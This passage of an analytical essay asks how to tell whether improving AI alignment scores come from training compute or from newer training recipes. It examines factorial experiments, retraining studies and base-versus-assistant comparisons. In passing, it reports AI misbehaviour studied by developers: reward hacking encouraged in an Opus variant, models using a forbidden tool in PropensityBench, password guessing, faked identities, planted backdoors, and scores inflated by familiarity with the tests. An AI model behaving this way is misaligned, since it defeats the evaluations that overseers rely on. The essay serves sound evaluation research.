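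Analysts are most likely to use training compute as their measured cause, and it nearly has this fault. Among notable models, it has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or 0.61 powers of ten, according to the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. If every model lay on that trend line, an analysis could attribute the whole 1.12 points a year in the running example to compute, at 1.8 points for each tenfold increase instead of 0.2.

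### What developers disclose

Companies that release a model's weights usually publish its number of parameters and often the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 6 gives a standard estimate of training compute, which *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) used for 56 models. By that estimate, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B used similar amounts of compute, although Llama 2 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters. The two would look very different if measured by size alone, as models were in the hospital-robot study.

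Technical reports also describe the kinds of data in a training recipe. According to the reports for Alibaba's Qwen and for Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the pretraining text includes instruction data, meaning examples of requests and good replies. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing them on benchmarks. But a regression needs the amount of each kind of data, and most developers of recent models keep their data private. Anthropic has been unusually open about the exercises that taught Mythos 5.1 to guess passwords, but its account covers only one kind of exercise in one model.

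With closed models, outsiders may not know which pretrained model a product started from. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. The claim does not come from OpenAI, but if it is right, these models have an old vintage for pretraining and a newer one for everything afterwards, and a single release date represents neither very well.

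A developer has all the records that outsiders lack, so it can realistically measure the causes that the dates stand for. Outsiders would mostly be guessing at the causal pathways.

### The two models nobody released

Experiments need fewer records because the experimenter decides what changes. Suppose a developer's new model uses ten times the compute of last year's model and a recipe one year newer, and its alignment score is 6.2, up from 5.0.

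| | Last year's compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's recipe | 5.0 | ? |
| This year's recipe | ? | 6.2 |

The release trend compares two opposite corners of this table, so it can't show whether compute or the recipe produced the 1.2 points. To find out, the developer trains two more models: the old recipe at the new scale, and the new recipe at the old scale. These are three of the possible results:

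| Old recipe, new scale | New recipe, old scale | Interaction | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 6.0 | 0 | Compute adds 0.2 with either recipe, and the new recipe adds 1.0 at either scale. |
| 6.2 | 5.0 | 0 | Compute produced the whole improvement. |
| 4.6 | 5.4 | 1.2 | Extra compute does harm with the old recipe and good with the new one. |

The interaction is the new recipe's gain at the new scale minus its gain at the old scale. In the bottom row that is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. When there is an interaction, it makes no sense to ask how much of the improvement came from the recipe, because the answer depends on which change is made first. If scaling comes first, it adds −0.4 and the recipe then adds +1.6. If the recipe comes first, it adds +0.4 and scaling then adds +0.8. Both orders end at 6.2, and there is no reason to call either one correct.

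Whether two changes interact can also depend on the units. Suppose a model misbehaves 40 per cent of the time, changing either the recipe or the scale alone lowers this to 20 per cent, and changing both lowers it to 10. Each change halves the rate with or without the other, so there is no interaction when effects are measured as ratios. There is one in percentage points, because the new recipe lowers the rate by 20 points at the old scale but only 10 at the new one.

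The 0.2 and 1.0 in the top row are the same two sums that the running example already treated as known. The experiment estimates them far better than a release record can, but even four perfect scores wouldn't show how much of either sum works through capability, so the solution line remains.

To learn more, the developer has to divide the recipe into parts. It might keep last year's behavioural training and change only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, so that effective compute rises by 0.5 powers of ten while physical compute stays the same. If the score rises by 0.1, βE is 0.2. An outsider can make the same comparison using two released models that supposedly share their behavioural training, but a developer who builds a pair for this purpose knows exactly what differs between them.

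This still assumes that the efficiency gain affects behaviour only through capability. That seems safe if the gain comes from an optimiser, but less safe if it comes from a better text collection, which may also contain more examples of decent conduct. The developer can check by raising efficiency in several unrelated ways. If these methods give different values of βE, at least one of them also affects behaviour by a route other than capability.

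### Retraining old designs

The fullest experiments of this kind so far are on capability. Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs from scratch at a range of sizes: an LSTM, the usual type of language model before 2017; a modern version of the Transformer, which replaced the LSTM; and a "retro" Transformer without four of the later improvements. For each design, they measured how much compute it took to reach a given prediction error.

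The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The later improvements helped about equally at every scale. So a single invention from 2017 yielded larger gains as compute budgets grew, and a plot of efficiency against year would have shown steady progress even if nobody had invented anything else.

By their extrapolation, efficiency rose 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The move to the Transformer contributed a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and amount of text contributed a 3.7-fold gain. The value of both changes depends on scale, and together they account for 88 per cent of the total rise, measured logarithmically. In their view, compute may explain most of what earlier studies credited to the passage of time. In one illustration, the same sequence of models gains 63 per cent a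 year in efficiency when they measure it against an LSTM, but nothing when they measure it against an ordinary recent Transformer.

These are large conclusions to draw from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the figure of 352 depends on extending a fitted curve well beyond the data. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the curves' exponents by a quarter, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain.

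Something similar could happen with alignment. If a training method from 2022 worked better on more capable models, scores would improve every year with no change to the method, and an analyst would credit the improvement to newer recipes. The equation E = C + gV would also need a term for the product of compute and vintage, since the gain from a recipe would depend on scale. That would help with identification, because the effect of capability would include a component that linear effects of compute and vintage couldn't reproduce, as long as the effect of the behavioural part of the recipe didn't also depend on scale.

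In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han tested every combination of seven model designs and seven text collections, one of each per year. Better text was worth a factor of 12.0 in compute and better designs a factor of 3.7. The sum of one effect for the design and one for the text explained 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores, and they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

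Their own multipliers suggest more interaction than that. Independent gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to about 44, but the joint gain they measured, 1.57 times a year, comes to only about 15 over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar gap, with improvements that should have multiplied to 21.7 but together gave 7.9. Perhaps the improvements partly fix the same weaknesses. The 88 per cent could still be right, because it describes scores and not compute. A developer who measures the parts of a recipe one at a time and multiplies the results will probably overstate their combined gain.

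### Giving old and new models the same training

Retraining from scratch is expensive. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran a cheaper experiment, in which they gave existing older and newer models the same extra training before testing them. They first posted their results in July 2024, and the models are now old, but the design is still useful.

They divided their 56 base models (models that have had only pretraining) into those released before and after November 2023. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on each test. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little,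 presumably because the newer ones had already seen plenty of similar material.

The researchers also produced the gap deliberately by giving some older models part of the practice material. These models beat untreated older models by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and further practice for both groups removed the difference. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no lead when the researchers judged each model by the answer to which it assigned the highest probability. The newer models led by 11 or 12 points when the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter. Much of the newer models' apparent progress in knowledge was therefore improvement at taking multiple-choice tests.

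The same design could test whether alignment scores improve because developers train on situations like those in the audits. An evaluator would give old and new models the same practice on audit-style scenarios and then compare them again. The old models might catch up because the practice made them better behaved in general, so the evaluator would also need the equivalent of changing the question format, such as putting the same temptations in an unfamiliar setting. If the new models' lead vanished there, that would suggest it came from familiarity with the test.

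*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), which builds on this method, reports that the same base model can get substantially different scores depending on which reasoning training set it practises on. The training set supplied with MMLU is mostly reading comprehension, although the test is about general knowledge. To avoid this problem, the paper uses reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set. I suspect the problem would be worse for alignment, since developers disagree about what good behaviour is.

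### Base models and what developers do to them

Some companies release both a base model and the assistant they made from it by post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Comparing the two holds pretraining fixed. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for several model families, measuring how well each model predicts people's choices in a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The study measures likeness to humans, not alignment, but the same design would work with an alignment score.

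Newer base models from the Qwen series predicted people better than older ones. Post-training made the predictions worse, and by more in each generation:

| Generation | Loss of human-likeness from instruction tuning, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

A trend across the finished assistants would have combined an improvement in pretraining with a growing loss from post-training, and might have shown very little of either. Post-training doesn't always cause such a loss. Centaur, which was instead trained to imitate people in such experiments, predicted human choices better than its base model did, even on tasks it had not seen.

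The comparison can't show why the loss grew. Alibaba may have changed its post-training, or the same post-training may have a larger effect on a newer base model. Telling these apart requires applying the old post-training to the new base model and the new post-training to the old one. The base models also aren't entirely free of instruction training, since Qwen's pretraining text already contains instruction data.

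*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) took two pretrained models and the instruction dataset that each had originally received, tuned both models on both datasets, and scored all four combinations on 32 cognitive biases. If biases come from instruction data, models with the same dataset should resemble each other, whereas if they come from pretraining, models with the same base should. Pretraining was the main source of the biases, and tuning shifted the results.

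*How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well models write practical instructions, found an interaction between pretraining and post-training. It applied the same post-training recipe to checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B from different stages of pretraining, and the gains depended on the base model being far enough through pretraining. An alignment method that does nothing for an old model might therefore work on a new one.

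OpenAI may have accidentally run a rough version of this experiment with GPT-4o and o3. In PropensityBench, o3 used the forbidden tool far less often than GPT-4o. If SemiAnalysis is right that the two models share a base model, new pretraining can't explain the improvement. But the later training also made o3 much more capable, which is the same difficulty as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Anthropic came closer to this experiment when it deliberately changed one thing, training a variant of Opus 4.8 on exercises that encourage reward hacking.

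### What stands in the way

The two models missing from the table of recipes and compute differ greatly in cost. Training a model with the new recipe at the old scale costs about as much as last year's model did. Training one with the old recipe at the new scale costs as much as a flagship and produces a model the developer doesn't want to sell. If compute and recipes had purely additive effects, the cheaper model would be enough to separate them, but testing whether the effects are additive requires the expensive model as well.

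Noise increases the number of training runs needed. Suppose that repeated runs of the same recipe give alignment scores with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The interaction combines four scores, so with one run per cell its standard error is 0.4. Reducing that to 0.05 would take 64 runs per cell. Patel and Han could manage only one run per cell, even with tiny models.

Experiments on post-training alone are cheaper because developers can reuse an existing base model. They are probably the most practical option for alignment, although the saving shrinks as companies use more of their compute for reinforcement learning. Outsiders can run them only on models with public weights, and companies don't always release the base versions. Binz and colleagues couldn't include the largest recent Qwen models because Alibaba hadn't released theirs. Outsiders can't even test a closed model once the company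 withdraws it from service.

Poorly chosen settings can also make an old method look worse than it is. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers long thought an older optimiser, SGD, was much worse than its successor Adam for training Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. Rerunning a 2023 alignment recipe with settings chosen for a 2026 model could have the same effect.

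Scale is also a problem, because Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations, about 1,300 times fewer than the 2023 training budget that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of the frontier. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room to store poor material as well as good. The problem is worse for alignment, because a model with 29 million parameters can't fake an identity or plant a backdoor in a software package. A small experiment can show how a training recipe affects simple habits, such as admitting ignorance, but the behaviour that worries people most may not appear in models cheap enough to train dozens of times.
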